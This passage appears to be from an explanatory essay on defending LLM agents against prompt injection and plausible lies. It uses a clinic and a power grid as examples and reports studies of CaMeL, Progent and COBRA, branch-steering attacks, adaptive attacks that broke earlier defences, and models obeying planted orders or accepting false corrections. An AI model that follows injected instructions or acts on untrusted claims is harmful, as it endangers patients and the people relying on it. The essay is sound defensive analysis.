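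The loss of usefulness seems smaller with better models. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a different set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

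Peters-Gill and colleagues also studied systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average, from none against GPT-5.5 to 36.1% against GPT-4.1. When each agent used CaMeL separately, the average fell to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent pasted untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the whole message as trusted. No attacks succeeded once the researchers made the agents send data separately from instructions. The clinic could easily make the same mistake by pasting the chatbot's summary into the instructions for the model that recommends treatment.

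These tests used fixed sets of attacks, but real attackers can adapt. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers broke twelve earlier defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, by tailoring attacks to each one. Those defences relied on a model to recognise or resist malicious text. Systems such as CaMeL use ordinary software to block the action, which should be harder to get around.

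There is little evidence on this yet. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules, and found that it reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. But they tried just one handwritten attack on a small model, and they work for a company developing similar security tools.

In January 2024, NIST warned in an earlier edition of its attack taxonomy that no foolproof defence existed and that the available ones lacked robust assurances. Isolation has since improved defences against planted instructions, but a false statement can mislead a system without containing an instruction.

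### A lie in a valid field

Isolation doesn't help when a patient hides a penicillin allergy, because the quarantined model correctly records the patient's false answer, "none", in the allergy field.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their design for screening résumés. A separate model reads each résumé and fills in fields such as years of experience, so a planted instruction can't damage other candidates' entries. It can still improve the applicant's own entry, but they note that a very good-looking résumé would do the same. Isolation in effect makes a planted instruction no more powerful than an ordinary lie, which is a real improvement for an email assistant but doesn't solve the clinic's main problem, ordinary lies.

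*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation. The model has to read data to make a decision, so false data can change the decision even if the model doesn't mistake the data for a command.

Even models that are good at ignoring planted orders can accept false information. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) asked five models to produce industrial documents, such as safety summaries for chemicals. Some of the planted text was an order to ignore the model's instructions, and some was a false correction to a fact. A Claude Sonnet model never obeyed the orders but accepted 45% of the false corrections. GPT-4o obeyed 30% of the orders and accepted all of the false corrections. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction looks like a normal part of the job. These rates don't directly measure the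 effect of a plain false value, which would give the model even less reason for suspicion because it comes without a request to change anything.

A lie can also determine which part of a fixed plan the system follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*. If the clinic's plan is to prescribe penicillin to patients without an allergy and refer the others to a doctor, a patient can choose the branch by lying about having an allergy.

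*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to clinical doses. On the 74 tasks that ordinary agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a single-model agent and 89.5% against the two-model design, so separating instructions from data gave almost no protection.

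The COBRA system sets limits on each branch before it reads any untrusted data. A critical value must come from the user's request or from a source that the plan authorises. COBRA rejects a critical value whose only source is an untrusted web page. If the plan has no acceptable source, COBRA asks the user before starting.

None of the 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded, and it completed 97% as many harmless tasks as the two-model design. However, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the resulting action broke the limits in force at that point. The result therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits, but is weaker evidence that it chooses the right ones. On a broader set of computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% with COBRA.

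CaMeL, FIDES and COBRA normally trust the user and distrust outside sources such as emails and web pages. At the clinic, the user is the patient, who may lie when asked for a missing dose. The clinic would need to treat its own rules as the trusted request and everything the patient says as untrusted data.

### What an unverified dose may change

Some treatments still depend on what the patient says, so the clinic needs a rule for using untrusted statements safely. One option is to let the system refer a case to a clinician because of an unverified dose, but never change the prescription because of it.

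Suppose a patient's record shows a dose of 10 milligrams. If the patient also reports 10, the system can renew the prescription at that dose. If the patient reports 30, the system sends both numbers to a clinician. If there is no record, it sends the case to a clinician. The system never copies the patient's number into the prescription, so a false report of 30 can't triple the dose, though it can waste a clinician's time. Utah's renewal pilot with Doctronic has a similar rule.

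More generally, let $A_0$ be the set of actions the clinic would allow on the basis of trusted records alone, and let $A(s)$ be the actions it allows after the patient makes statement $s$. The rule is that

$$A(s) \subseteq A_0 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

A statement can only remove options, so a lie can't make the system do anything the records alone wouldn't have allowed.

This doesn't fully solve the problem of hidden facts. If a patient hides a penicillin allergy that isn't in the record, penicillin stays in $A_0$. The rule is therefore safe only if the clinic would be willing to prescribe every drug in $A_0$ without asking the patient anything. It should leave out any other drug until a clinician or a test has confirmed that the drug is suitable.

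The rule also delays honest patients whose dose has just changed, and it gives attackers a way to overload the clinicians. Suppose a clinic has 30 mismatched doses a day and its clinicians can review 50. An attacker who adds 40 false mismatches a day creates a backlog that grows by 20 cases a day. Confirming patients' identities makes this attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

A power grid operator can't refer a forecast to someone else and wait, so the fallback has to be a safer action. An operator who doubts the weather data could start the reserve plant in the earlier example whenever the forecast exceeds 950 megawatts, instead of 1,000. On the day when true demand is 1,005 megawatts, the attacker would have to lower the forecast by at least 55 megawatts instead of 10. However, the operator would sometimes pay to run the plant when it isn't needed.

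### Why a model can be certain and wrong

In Huawei's design, the system falls back when the model's certainty drops below a threshold. A medical system that can't give a definite answer about a drug or dose should reply "Consult the doctor".

The threshold should depend on the costs. Suppose a wrong prescription costs $c$, a referral costs $r$, and the model's answer is right with probability $p$. Acting on the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, so the system should act only if

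$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{c}.$$

If a wrong prescription is 50 times as costly as a referral, the threshold is 98%.

This works for cases that the model finds difficult, but a false input may make a case look easy. The model's certainty usually reflects how well its answer fits the input, not whether the input is true. If $q$ is the chance that the input is false, the probability of a right answer is really

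$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{true}} + q\,p_{\text{false}},$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ and $p_{\text{false}}$ are the probabilities of a right answer when the input is true and when it is false.

For example, a model may give a 99% probability that penicillin suits a patient who reports no allergies. If 4% of such reports are false and penicillin is wrong for all of those patients, the real probability is $0.96 \times 0.99 \approx 95\%$. That is below the threshold for referring the case, but the system doesn't refer it because the model's output is still 99%.

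The clinic might be able to estimate $q$ for honest mistakes by comparing old conversations with later test results. Estimating it for lies is harder, because $q$ then depends on who has something to gain. A threshold could even favour liars, because a patient who has memorised the textbook symptoms of an illness may give clearer answers than one who has it. The system might then refer the honest patient and accept the liar's answers.

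Anomaly detectors can provide a warning that doesn't depend on the model's certainty. Huawei proposes that when the estimated risk is high, the system should reject the model's suggestion and hand control to a person. This helps only with attacks the detector flags. An attacker could also trigger the alarm deliberately, so the fallback has to be practical to use often.

### Two models and one false input

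Redundancy can look very effective on paper. Suppose an attack fools each of two models 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools both only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time. If the failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance is

$$0.01 + 0.09\rho.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, and the second model adds nothing.

The benefit also depends on how the system combines the answers. If the attack fools each model independently, a system that acts only when both models agree has a 1% chance of both being fooled. There is an 18% chance that only one is fooled, and the system then refers the decision to a person. If either model can trigger an action alone, the attack succeeds 19% of the time, so adding the second model makes the system less safe.

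Independence between models is hard to achieve. Huawei cites research showing that an input designed to fool one model can also fool another trained on the same data. Training the models on different data should help against inputs that exploit one model's quirks and against poisoning that affects only one of the training sets.

Training two models differently doesn't protect against a false input if both respond to it correctly. If two good demand models receive the same falsely high winter temperature, both will forecast too little demand. Their agreement may make the operator more confident in the wrong forecast.

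The models need different evidence as well as different training. One could forecast from the weather data and another from demand over the past few hours. The second model might be less accurate on an ordinary day, but falsified temperatures wouldn't affect it directly. At the clinic, one model could read the conversation and another the pharmacy record, with any disagreement going to a clinician. For industrial documents, Watson and colleagues similarly recommend comparing several sources of truth.

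### What a reviewer can add

Most of these fallbacks end with a person, who may also miss the error. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate reviewers. Neither paper measures how often either problem occurs.

Reviewers who usually agree with the system aren't necessarily alert. In Utah, at least one doctor agreed with 97% of the renewals that the system recommended, but a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have had a similar agreement rate. A clinic could test its reviewers by occasionally including cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

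Reviewers also need information that the model didn't have or didn't pass on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that a doctor reading a chatbot's summary would probably notice clearly malicious text, although an attacker might hide it with invisible characters. A plausible lie contains nothing to alert the doctor, but labels showing where each claim came from could provide the warning that the Doctronic note lacked, for example "30 mg according to the patient, 10 mg in the record".

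The timing of a review matters too. COBRA presents its questions before it reads any untrusted content, so a malicious web page can't produce a misleading request for approval. A clinic's doctors could similarly decide in advance which drugs, maximum doses and sources are acceptable, and then review individual cases only when the sources conflict. In the earlier example, they would carefully review 30 cases a day instead of glancing at every request.

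The doctors would then never see lies that don't contradict anything, such as hiding a side effect. Random checks would catch a few of these lies and let the clinic estimate how common they are.
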